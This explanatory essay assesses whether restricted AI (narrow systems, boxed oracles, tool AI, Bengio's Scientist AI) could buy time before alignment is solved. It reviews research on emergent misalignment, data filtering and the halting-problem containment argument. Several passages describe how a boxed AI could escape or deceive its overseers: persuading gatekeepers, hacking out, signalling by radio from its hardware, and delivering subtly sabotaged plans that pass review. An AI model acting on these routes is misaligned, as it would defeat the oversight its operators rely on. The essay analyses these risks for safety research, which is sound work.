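# Buying time with restricted AI: the objections and the replies

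## What the proposal is and what it assumes

Restricted AI is capable AI that its developers deliberately limit in skills, access to the world, or output. Some researchers and independent writers propose using it to hold off a catastrophe until somebody finds a fundamental solution, meaning a way to make very capable AI reliably pursue what its makers intend without relying on restrictions. Researchers call the underlying problem alignment, and nobody yet knows how to solve it for systems much more capable than people.

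The proposal responds to a problem of timing. Companies in the United States, China and Europe are building ever stronger general-purpose AI systems. Several openly aim to build superintelligence, AI that surpasses the best human experts at essentially all intellectual work, but their plans for controlling it are thin. Euronews (2025) reported that independent analysts had found no company with a testable plan for keeping highly capable AI under human control. In July 2026, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The highest grade for "existential safety" was a D+, and six companies got an F. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their systems came near certain danger thresholds. Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even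 as capabilities grow* (2026), pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of the reviewers share its worries. A more lenient panel might well have given higher grades, but no company had a fundamental solution to the control problem.

One way to gain time is to agree on a delay. *AI 2040* (AI Futures, 2026) describes a scenario in which humanity postpones superintelligence until 2040 and makes all AI research public in the meantime. The restricted AI proposal is instead to keep building capable machines but leave out, or wall off, whatever makes them dangerous.

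The proposal has two versions, which discussions often conflate. In the first, governments would impose the limits on everyone, so restricted systems would only need to be good enough that people accept them in place of unrestricted ones. In the second, a single cautious group would build a restricted system before anyone builds an unrestricted one, and use its answers to prevent everyone else from building unrestricted systems. The answers would have to be much more useful in the second version.

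### Limits on skills, access and outputs

A limit on skills produces a narrow system, which can do one kind of task well and, by design, little else. Examples include chess programs and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, explains narrowness through predictability. A top chess program makes moves that no human could foresee, but it will predictably do nothing except play chess. General-purpose systems have no such fixed range of behavior. OpenAI trained the language model GPT-4 to generate text accurately, and it picked up many abilities that its trainers neither predicted nor intended.

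Limiting an AI's access produces a boxed system, which runs in isolation and can affect the world only through a controlled output channel. For example, an AI could write and test software on a sealed computer with no network connection. It could take any action on that machine, but only the finished program would leave, on a disk, after people had inspected it.

An oracle is a boxed system that only answers questions. For example, a chemist asks whether a compound will be stable at room temperature, and the oracle returns a line of text. The software-writing AI in the last paragraph is boxed but is not an oracle, because it also runs experiments. Usage in the literature is looser. According to Arbital, an online encyclopedia of alignment ideas, people often assume that oracles are boxed and sometimes treat the study of oracles and the study of boxing as one subject. Here, an oracle is always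 boxed. A commercial chatbot that can browse the web and run programs is neither boxed nor an oracle, even if it spends most of its time answering questions.

These limits are independent. AlphaFold is narrow, but it doesn't need to be boxed. An oracle can have entirely general knowledge, and most oracles in the literature do.

"Tool" is the most ambiguous of the terms, because two writers have given it different meanings. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, introduced it in 2011 with the example of Google Maps. As the reference entry *Tool AI* explains, the program plots a route and shows it to the user instead of driving the car. Karnofsky also claimed, in a passage reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, that Google Maps has no "utility" that it seeks to maximize. Unlike an oracle, which may well have goals that its box is there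 to contain, a tool in Karnofsky's sense has no goals.

Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, uses the word "tool" for a wider class. He reads the initials of AGI (artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks) as three separate properties: autonomy, or acting without supervision; generality, or breadth of skill; and intelligence, or competence at mental work. Humans combine all three, and he thinks a machine that did so at or above top human level would be beyond control. He calls AI without that combination tool AI. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous but neither general nor especially capable. A small language model is general but weak and passive. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, is extremely capable but does only one thing. Aguirre also counts passive, general "oracles" as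 tools, and even some agents, if they are narrow enough and their makers can guarantee limits on what they do. By a guarantee he means a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe it, as engineers supply in other safety-critical fields.

He doesn't claim that tools are harmless, and his own example of one is a chainsaw, which he compares with a pet tiger. He also concedes in a footnote that greatly increasing any one of the three properties tends to increase the others, and that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that can't easily be made autonomous. This concession is important because the case for restriction depends on the designers' limits staying in place.

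### How the idea developed

People have objected to the idea for about as long as it has existed. In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute (a nonprofit that worked on the dangers of advanced AI), argued that a powerful optimizer without human values is frightening "even if it only 'wants to answer questions'". *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* describes some ways that rewarding a system for right answers could cause trouble. The system might steer its users toward easy questions, or change the world to make it easier to predict. Karnofsky meant his tool to avoid this problem. He agreed that AI agents with goals of their own were dangerous but thought that developers had no need to build them, a view that did not persuade Yudkowsky.

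The first long academic treatment was Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's *Thinking inside the box* (2012), in the journal *Minds and Machines*. The three Oxford researchers defined an oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. They reviewed the available methods of controlling one and concluded that an oracle might be safer than unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

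A companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, gives reasons to box a superintelligent oracle even though it could probably talk or trick its way out. One reason is that imperfect precautions still remove some dangers. A machine with no manipulators and no factory cannot build a means of escape, which leaves persuasion and trickery as its main routes. Boxing can also be combined with other methods, such as shaping the oracle's motives or checking a random sample of its answers.

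The companion paper argues that a safe oracle is an easier target than a safe autonomous AI. If libertarians, communists, Kantians and environmentalists each tried to build an autonomous AI that they would regard as safe, each group would have to put most of its own values into the machine, and the machines would differ accordingly. If each group tried to build a safe oracle instead, they would all want an AI that stays in its box and answers accurately. A description of the oracle can therefore leave out nearly everything on which the groups disagree. The paper uses length of description as a rough measure of difficulty, and on that basis it estimates that a safe autonomous AI is many orders of magnitude harder to build.

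The comparison is fair but limited, because it measures how long a goal takes to describe rather than how hard it is to give a system that goal. Developers today train their systems on data and rewards; they don't write a goal down and install it. "Answer accurately and stay put" is short, but nobody knows how to make sure a trained system has adopted it. The paper advises against taking the calculation too literally.

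Ten years later a forum essay, *An AI-in-a-box success model* (2022), proposed using an oracle to buy time. It responded to despair among people working on alignment with a plan that would be hard to execute and might fail, but had at least a chance of working. It argues that more kinds of AI can serve safely as an oracle than can safely run free. Building a safe oracle may therefore be considerably easier than solving alignment, and perhaps quick enough to keep pace with less careful developers. Oracles would also be so useful that, even under burdensome precautions, their operators might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Under the plan, people would draw up the long-term strategy themselves and ask the oracle mainly for technical pieces that they could test quickly.

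In early 2025, a forum writer argued that containment has an advantage over alignment because a partly contained AI still gives people more time, while a partly aligned one could be catastrophic. In response to the objection that a superintelligence might steer the world through subtle suggestions, the writer said that even this worst case would allow valuable time for work on alignment, which seemed unlikely to succeed before 2030.

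That reply holds if the worst case is a box that works for some years and then fails. It's much weaker if people act early on bad advice from the boxed system, because the system then makes the harm come sooner. Boxing one company's system also does nothing to slow down other developers. The writer falls back on government regulation to slow them, so much of the delay would have to come from regulation.

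### Three risks, and two ways for an answer to be bad

The 2022 essay lists three main ways in which an oracle could go wrong. The AI may persuade its human gatekeepers to release it. Yudkowsky had shown that this was conceivable by playing a boxed AI and talking some volunteers into letting him out. The AI may also escape by technical means, such as hacking or using its hardware to generate radio waves to reach people outside. Or it may stay in the box and manipulate the gatekeepers through its work, giving them plans that look good but contain subtle flaws that benefit the AI and for which it avoids blame.

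The author thinks operators can guard against both persuasion and technical escape, though the countermeasures are expensive. Operators can keep the AI's answers short, tell it as little as possible about themselves, start a fresh copy on new hardware so that it cannot gradually learn about the person asking, and shield an air-gapped machine (one with no connection to any network) against stray signals.

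The author calls flawed plans "the most devastating" of the risks, though people raise them much less often. The essay's extreme case is an oracle that would rather have another AI rule the world than its own operators. Every answer from such a system would be unhelpful and manipulative. Stronger containment would not help, because the system delivers its plan through the channel the designers built for it, reviewers approve the plan, and people carry it out.

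For this reason the author supplements the box by proposing two kinds of oracle whose motives would make sabotage unlikely. A myopic oracle cares only about its reward for the current question, so it gains nothing from a scheme that would benefit it later. A "reversely-aligned" oracle need not be friendly, but it would much rather its operators stayed in power than another AI took over, and it won't run significant risks to gain power for itself. Either would be a modest form of alignment, which the author hopes is easier to achieve than the very hard alignment problem it replaces. That hope is open to doubt, since a reader who liked the idea of a myopic oracle replied that there was no known way to verify or enforce myopia.

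Bad answers come in two kinds that need different defenses. One is a hazardous output, an answer that causes serious harm when someone reads or uses it, whether or not the system intended the harm. For example, an oracle for virologists might correctly explain which mutations would help a virus spread. The system would be working as designed, and the answer would be dangerous because it is correct. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* includes the general point that people can misuse even a safe and successfully boxed oracle. Aguirre would put an expert virology system under stricter licensing even if it were narrow and passive.

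A deceptive output is an answer that the system chose because it will pass review while serving an end the overseers would reject. The overseers are the people who decide whether to accept and use an output, along with any tools they rely on. Examples of deceptive outputs include the flawed plans in the 2022 essay and the "poison pills" in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, which are brilliant technologies with a defect that nobody can detect.

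A booby-trapped reactor design would be both hazardous and deceptive, but the distinction is still useful because a defense against hazard may not stop deception, and vice versa. For example, checking the virologists' answer for accuracy would only confirm that it works, and a ban on questions about viruses would not catch a weakness that an oracle had planted in the plans for a bridge.

### The argument in five premises

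Defenders rarely set the case out in full. Put together, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers can keep the system narrow and isolated.
2. The system's answers do no harm in themselves.
3. Overseers can tell good answers from bad ones.
4. The answers that overseers accept are strong enough to buy time.
5. The time gained is worth its cost.

If all five are true, people have good reason to build restricted AI and use it to hold off catastrophe while the search for a fundamental solution goes on.

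Hazardous outputs threaten the premise that answers are harmless, and deceptive outputs threaten the premise that overseers can tell good answers from bad ones. Even when the system is honest, overseers can go wrong because of a specification gap. An oracle might prove exactly the mathematical statement they typed in, but that statement might not capture what they meant.

How strong the answers must be to buy time depends on who else is building AI. If rivals are close behind and no government restrains them, the answers may have to enable a pivotal act, an action that stops anyone else from building an AI that causes catastrophe. If regulation already holds rivals back, much weaker answers will be enough. The cost in the last premise includes money, delay, and the years researchers could have spent on a fundamental solution or on campaigning for a halt.

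A critic needs to refute only one of the five premises to defeat the argument, but moderate doubts about several also add up. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, and treats them as independent, should put the chance that all five are true at about 33% (0.8⁵). At 90% each, the figure is 59%.

But the premises are linked in a way that is awkward for the defender. Shorter answers, stronger isolation and a smaller range of skills all make the system more likely to be safe, but less likely to produce anything that changes the course of events. The safe-but-useless trade-off is the claim that restrictions tight enough to make an AI safe also remove the power that would make it worth having. Arbital's *AI boxing* treats the central difficulty of the approach as finding a channel that an AI cannot use to manipulate its operators but that still carries information important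 enough to matter. Its example is a boxed AI that reliably reports whether theorems people have chosen in advance have proofs in standard set theory. Such a system might well be safe, but nobody knows how to use it to save the world.

The defender can also make this kind of argument with weaker premises than the ones above. Isolation may only need to hold against a system somewhat more capable than people, for the months or years in which they use it, rather than forever against any conceivable intelligence. Overseers need not be able to judge every answer if they ask only questions whose answers they can test. Actual proposals already make concessions like these. The 2012 oracle and its 2022 descendant are general systems in a box, so their designers give up narrowness and rely on isolation. Aguirre's tools mostly have no box, and he relies on limited autonomy and guarantees.

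Each concession makes the proposal depend more on another assumption. Designers who give up narrowness need a box that can hold a general intelligence, which may understand its gatekeepers and its own hardware better than a chess program could. If overseers can judge only the answers they can test quickly, those answers have to be enough to buy the time needed.

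## Whether a capable system can be kept narrow

"Narrow" can mean that a system was trained on one kind of task, that it can do only one kind of task, or that it has no goals of its own, whatever it can do. It is easy to argue that a system is narrow in one of these senses and then assume that it is narrow in another.

Narrow training, narrow abilities and a lack of goals don't always occur together. GPT-4 was trained on the narrow task of predicting text but had very broad abilities. A chess program can only play chess, yet it is highly goal-directed, because it searches for moves that lead to a win. A tool in Karnofsky's sense, meaning a program without goals, could in principle contain knowledge about everything.

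Narrow knowledge and a lack of goals protect against different dangers. Even a malicious system can't explain how to make a virus if it has no knowledge of virology. A system without goals may have extensive knowledge of deception, but it has no reason to deceive its overseers.

### Red cars and blue cars

The best-known objection to narrow capability is an item in *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster, on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He writes that the methods training finds most easily for solving the problems people want solved also solve problems people would rather the system not solve. His example is that nobody can build a system that drives red cars but not blue ones, because "all red-car-driving algorithms generalize to the capability to drive blue cars".

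Whether a capable system can be kept narrow depends on how much machinery the wanted and unwanted skills share. The car analogy is a favorable one, since a car's color has nothing to do with driving it. It fits software security well, because finding a flaw in a program to repair it is nearly the same skill as finding one to break in. It fits poorly when the skills have little in common. AlphaGo's skill at Go doesn't let it drive a car, and AlphaFold is superb at predicting protein shapes but can't hold a conversation, let alone talk a guard into opening a door.

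Another item in *AGI Ruin* strengthens the argument. Training takes enormous numbers of attempts, most of them failures. Developers can let a system play a million games of Go, but they can't let it fail a million times at building nanotechnology, or at anything else big enough to stop rival AI projects. A system that succeeds at such a task must therefore apply what it learned on cheaper and safer problems to a situation far outside its training. If its abilities extend that far, its designers can hardly count on them to extend only to the tasks the designers intended.

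By the same reasoning, the objection is weakest where a system can practice the real task with little effort or risk. Mathematics is like this, because a computer can check a formal proof with very little computation and a failed proof harms nobody. Yudkowsky made a concession about mathematics.

### The shallow theorem prover

Yudkowsky made this concession in a debate with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, which *Pivotal acts from Math AIs* quotes at length. He imagined aliens who would hand over an aligned superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a hard problem in number theory. He thought this would give people a plausible though uncertain way to save the world. Developers could try to build a "shallow mind" that practiced on its own proofs until it had memorized a vast number of fairly simple patterns. It would never understand mathematics as deeply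 as people do, but wide memory and deep search might be enough to find the proof. Yudkowsky said that his "model of intelligence does not rule it out".

The story includes aliens because nobody knows of a theorem whose proof would save the world by itself. The shallow prover would be safer only if it reached its proofs differently from human mathematicians, who Yudkowsky thinks reuse the reasoning that people developed for chipping stone axes and dealing with one another. A system that learned to prove theorems in the human way might pick up some of those other abilities too. Developers would therefore need some way to tell how their prover reached its proofs.

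AI systems proved major theorems in 2026, but that alone doesn't settle whether a shallow prover could work. A general model's proof shows that broad ability is enough for the task, but a narrower system might also have succeeded.

It is hard to say how much of a general model's mathematical skill comes from broad training and how much from heavy practice on problems with checkable answers. One test would be to give a system the same mathematical practice without the broad training and measure how good it gets. But a company that already sells one system for every purpose has little commercial reason to build a second that only proves theorems, so even if a narrow prover is possible, someone would have to want it because it is narrow.

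### Specialists made from general models

A cheap way to make a specialized model is to fine-tune a general one, which means training it further on a single task. Fine-tuning can also change how the model behaves outside that task. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that after they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code, it gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment.

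In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to eight kinds of bad advice, including health, law, mathematics and car maintenance. In each field they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions, with correct and incorrect answers. They fine-tuned copies of the model on either the correct or the incorrect answers, then tested them with 44 prompts on other subjects. Only the copies trained on incorrect answers became broadly misaligned. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

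Wang and colleagues also produced misalignment without showing the model written examples of bad answers. They used reinforcement learning to reward incorrect answers. In this method, the model produces its own answers and receives only a score for each, which carries far less information than a written example.

Researchers traced the misalignment of GPT-4o copies fine-tuned on bad advice to patterns of internal activity, above all one they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern in the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and weakening it in the fine-tuned copies suppressed their misalignment. A natural reading is that GPT-4o had already learned from its original training text what a malicious character sounds like, and fine-tuning on bad advice led it to take on that role.

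It is less certain how robust the effect is and how easily developers can reverse it. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples completely suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment so thoroughly that a further round of risky advice had no effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid improvement disappeared, and they could misalign the model again.

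Other experiments also found patchy effects. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the misalignment was broad but uneven across questions, and that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicted where it would appear. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), researchers fine-tuned six models on data that was half bad advice and half ordinary chat. Only one became significantly misaligned, with about 18% of its answers misaligned.

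Emergent misalignment is real, but it depends heavily on details such as answer length and what else is in the training data. Ordinary data seems to dilute the problem, but nobody can yet give a designer a complete list of the details that matter.

All these experiments started with general models, whose training data included text about many kinds of villains. A network trained only on protein data has no toxic persona to bring out. The findings are therefore evidence against turning a general model into a specialist, but have little bearing on a system that developers train from scratch on one kind of data. They also concern conduct rather than skill. Training GPT-4o on bad advice about cars made it more likely to suggest robbing a bank, but did not teach it how to rob one.

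### Leaving a subject out

Developers can also train a general model from scratch and leave one dangerous subject out of its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) did this with language models of 6.9 billion parameters, training each on 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests, but no better than chance on questions about dangerous biology when the format hid the alternative answers.

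The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. After 10,000 training steps, the filtered models were still substantially resistant to relearning it. Their resistance lasted more than ten times as long as that of models whose knowledge the researchers had tried to suppress after training.

O'Brien and colleagues say the attack was small in absolute terms. It used about 0.06% as much text as the original training and took 17 hours on two processors. They suspect that good data would be a bigger obstacle for an attacker than computing power, since the dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make.

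Later experiments produced very different figures:

- Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, filtered biology out of the Wikipedia articles on which they trained a model of 254 million parameters. It took 85 to 92 million tokens of biology to undo this, depending on how strict the filter had been. They also tried confining biology to one part of the network during training and then deleting that part, which took 92 million tokens to undo. Suppressing the knowledge after training took only 13 million.
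- Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medicine out of the training data for a model of about a billion parameters. It took just 0.10 million tokens of medical papers to undo this, or roughly one for every 200,000 tokens of original training. When they also interrupted training at regular intervals to make the model worse at predicting medical text, the figure rose to 2.09 million, about twenty times as much.

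These numbers aren't directly comparable. Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting when a model could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model, and some of that improvement may have come from learning the style of such papers. O'Brien and colleagues tested for particular facts. Even so, filtering seems to only delay anyone who has a copy of the model and suitable data. This is a serious weakness if developers release their models publicly, but it matters less if one cautious group keeps the only copy and doesn't want to retrain it.

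It also matters how much useful knowledge is lost along with the dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual medical words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. It scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions and slightly worse than normal on biology, with no measurable loss in other fields. The result is a partial counterexample to the red-car argument, since medicine and biology overlap a great deal.

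Filters also miss things, and a model can learn from what they miss. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI language model, picked up some basic French from occasional scraps of it in English training documents. A filter strict enough to catch everything hazardous will remove harmless material too. According to Shilov and colleagues, the filter in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but fewer than half of the documents it flagged were hazardous.

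A deeper limit is that filtering removes facts but not the ability to use them. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models did well on questions about biological threats when given a passage containing the answer. They also suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity.

The most worrying skills in a boxed AI include persuasion, planning and deception. Novels, histories and business emails are full of examples, so developers could not remove these skills by filtering a small set of documents out of the training data. This complicates the proposal to buy time. A system meant to help with alignment research would also need to understand deception, because deception is part of what it would study.

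### Predictors without goals

If developers can't remove the dangerous skills, they could try to build a system that has no motive to use them. This is the idea behind Scientist AI, which Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Bengio has since pursued it at LawZero, a nonprofit he founded. The system would form theories about how the world works and use them to estimate the probability of answers to questions. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe agency as a combination of the actions available to a system, its pursuit of goals, and its intelligence. They plan to limit the actions and the goals while letting the intelligence grow.

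Because programmers had written Google Maps and knew what it did, Karnofsky could say that it had no goals. Nobody can read a large neural network the way programmers read code. Scientist AI is an attempt to describe a kind of training that would justify saying a network has no goals.

The central part of Scientist AI, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, for which the Predictor returns 0.05. Ordinary language models learn to continue human writing, much of which expresses desires and schemes. For Scientist AI, developers would rewrite most of the training text as records of who said what. "Red is the best color" would become the fact that a certain person said so. The Predictor would then have to explain why people say things and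 estimate whether they are right, without learning to talk like them.

A Predictor would have an incentive to make its forecasts come true if its training rewarded forecasts for coming true after people had acted on them. LawZero compares this to a footballer who forecasts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then, playing for Brazil, throws the game. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, therefore also require training to use a fixed set of data and to ignore all consequences of releasing a prediction, a condition they call consequence-invariance. Developers may add later observations only to the data for a new training run.

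Training could still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. For this case the 2026 paper proves an upper limit:

*probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R*

Suppose all possible Predictors are sorted into groups that fit the training data about equally well. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors. In their example, a Predictor screens a mental health chatbot's messages. For the chatbot to seriously harm 100 users over 100 risky messages each, the Predictor would have to underestimate the danger 10,000 times. If one Predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

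That number assumes independence, which the theorem does not. A single bias, such as always underrating harm to lonely people, could produce all 10,000 errors. *R* would then be at least as large as the share of Predictors with that bias, which nobody has measured. Bengio and colleagues describe the number as illustrative and acknowledge that they have not established that *R* is small for any specific danger. They also argue, without proving it, that *C* is small. They specify what the program that rewrites the training text must do, but they have not built it, and they leave experiments to future work. The theorem is useful because it identifies *R* and *C* as quantities that would have to be small, but nobody yet knows whether they are.

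### Whether hard problems need an agent

Another objection is that a system can't solve hard problems without searching for plans, and that searching for plans is most of what makes something an agent. In the debate with Ngo, Yudkowsky points out that mathematicians want to prove smaller theorems on the way to larger ones. He argues that a system that only predicts text, like the early language model GPT-3, would need something around it to direct it, such as the kind of search used by AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself.

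His own reply is that the search might be powerful enough without being "reflective", which roughly means reasoning about itself. He therefore thought it plausible that a superhuman prover of formal theorems that was not an agent would be much easier to build.

That reply is convincing for formal mathematics because the search can choose only steps in a proof, and no sequence of such steps includes misleading an operator or acquiring more computers. When the task is to design a company's strategy or run a laboratory, some of the available actions involve people and machines, so the same kind of search could find manipulative plans simply because they work.

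Bengio and colleagues would put any search or planning in a separate program, the scaffold, which people could read and audit. The Predictor would check the scaffold's proposals and block dangerous ones. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, and a 30% chance that releasing this estimate would cause serious harm, so the scaffold withholds the answer.

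The 2026 paper's proof covers the component that predicts but not the safety of agentic scaffolds. For many ambitious tasks, the danger would come from the component that plans. *AI Safety* (2026) likewise treats the Predictor as one useful part of a larger system that still needs independent verification and operational controls.

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that a system without goals could still tell people to build one with goals. If asked how to cure cancer, it might truthfully describe a plan whose first step is to build an AI agent. The check that screens answers before release is meant to catch such cases, but it would have to detect the danger in a plan that might also cure cancer.

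The same critic thinks Scientist AI would be bad at science, because researchers learn by seeking out information, and observation alone often can't show which of two things causes the other. An AI that never acts would fall behind AIs that run their own experiments. One commenter replied that some assumptions about causes are easy to find, such as that causes come before effects and that people usually use causal language correctly. The critic answered that this would produce an index of what people already know rather than a scientist.

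As a compromise, people could run the experiments and add the results to the data for the next Predictor, which consequence-invariance allows. This would answer much of the objection about causes, since somebody would be intervening in the world. But it would be slower than letting an AI run the experiments itself, and the delay might make a cautious group lose a race against less careful developers.

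## Whether isolation holds, and whether anyone would keep it

Developers who want a system with broad abilities, but can't show that it lacks dangerous goals, have to rely on isolating it, or "boxing" it. People often dismiss boxing by saying that nobody can contain something smarter than themselves. This mixes up three claims: that nobody can guarantee isolation in principle, that boxes fail in practice, and that owners would open them anyway. A box could work for years without any guarantee, and a developer could open even an excellent one within a month.

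### The halting argument

The claim about guarantees rests on a theorem. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue that total containment is impossible because of limits on what any computer can calculate. They assume, in the defender's favor, that someone has written perfectly reliable rules for preventing harm in a programming language. Containment requires a checking program, Harm, that takes any program R and any input D and determines whether running R on D will hurt people. A second program runs R only if Harm outputs no.

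The proof that Harm can't exist uses the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can take every possible program and input and always say correctly whether the program will eventually stop. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose Harm exists and always finishes with the right answer.
2. Take any program T and any input I, and write a new program called HaltHarm. It first runs T on I, with no connection to the outside world. If that run finishes, it does something that harms people.
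3. HaltHarm does harm if T stops on I, and does none if T runs forever.
4. Harm's verdict on HaltHarm therefore reveals whether T stops. In symbols, Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) is true exactly when T(I) halts.
5. T and I could be anything, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that impossible, so Harm can't exist.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens a safe only if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, so the program is harmless if and only if the conjecture is true, which nobody has proved. Pérez-Acle tested the program on every even number up to about two million and the safe stayed shut, but no amount of further testing could show that it always will.

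Alfonseca and colleagues get from programs in general to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program, and that its input, the state of the world, could contain any program. Judging the machine would then mean judging every program. Nothing else in the proof has to do with intelligence, so it applies just as well to ordinary programming languages, in which people write safe software every day.

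The theorem also counts a machine as contained only if the control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it run otherwise. A computer buried in concrete would not qualify, because the concrete stops the harmless runs too. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a box whose designers are willing to refuse many harmless things to stop the harmful ones.

### Programs that can be checked

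A designer only needs to judge the programs that will run, rather than every possible program. In its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), CSER, a research center on existential risk at Cambridge, points out that no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Engineers can likewise prove things about a particular program, and they can write it to make the proof easier. CSER adds that designers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, much as people choose their computations for reasons even though they could in principle carry out any computation with pencil and paper.

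Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply. They say that formal verification, which means proving mathematically that software meets its specification, works only for highly restricted programs such as those that schedule trains. They think a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change could not work under such restrictions. They may be right, but this is a judgment about engineering that the theorem does not support.

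The main obstacle to checking a neural network is the number of possible inputs. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) notes that an ordinary network performs a fixed amount of computation and always stops. If its input has L bits, one could in principle check all 2ᴸ inputs. But 300 bits, fewer than 40 characters of plain text, already allow about 10⁹⁰ inputs. The halting problem returns when developers run the network in an open-ended loop, as they do to make an agent, unless they limit the number of steps.

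A more practical method is to approve only programs that a checker can recognize as safe. Pérez-Acle proves that this works as long as the approved list includes everything that must be allowed and nothing that must be refused. Some operating systems already vet small add-on programs this way. The drawback is that some safe programs are refused too. Pérez-Acle's simplest list admitted 71.9% of the safe machines among tiny model machines with three internal states, but only 47.3% among those with five.

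Pérez-Acle also generated 2.2 million random programs to see how often the hard cases arise. Only 1.6% were unsafe, and running the programs for 128 steps exposed every unsafe one he could identify. This suggests that the hard cases are rare in ordinary software unless somebody sets out to write them. A boxed AI that writes programs for its overseers might write them deliberately if it wanted to get out.

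It may be much more realistic to prove things about a sandbox, which is software that restricts what another program can do, than about the AI inside it. A sandbox can be far smaller and simpler than a neural network. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, explain how a finite proof can cover an unlimited number of runs. The prover finds a property that holds when a program starts, that every step preserves, and that rules out the harm in question. For a sandbox, nothing needs to be proved about the program inside, provided every way out passes through the sandbox's checks.

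Kang and Kim list four ways such a proof could still fail. The software that checks the proof may have bugs, the underlying mathematics may be inconsistent, the formal definition of safety may not capture what people mean by safety, and the real machine may differ from the mathematical model of it. The last is a particular worry for a box, because a hostile system inside would be looking for such differences. The proof would also not cover the people who read the output.

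*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that boxing and similar methods always give up generality, speed of checking, or exactness of the guarantee. This resembles the safe-but-useless trade-off, but neither this argument nor the halting argument establishes how much usefulness a developer has to give up. The halting argument rules out a perfect checker for all programs, but not a system that is both easy enough to check and capable enough to buy time. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate methods might make the error rate as small as anyone likes, though never zero. A small error rate matters much less if the box only has to hold for a year.

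### Talking to the gatekeeper

In 2002, Yudkowsky tried to show that the person who talks to a boxed AI is a weak point. People kept telling him that they would simply refuse to release it, whatever it said. He offered to play the AI in a private text chat of at least two hours, and to pay the other player $10 if they didn't let him out. Under the rules he later wrote down, the gatekeeper had to keep talking but could refuse for any reason or none. The AI player could not offer real bribes, and did not win by tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release or by getting them to accept the blueprint for a machine that a real AI could use to escape.

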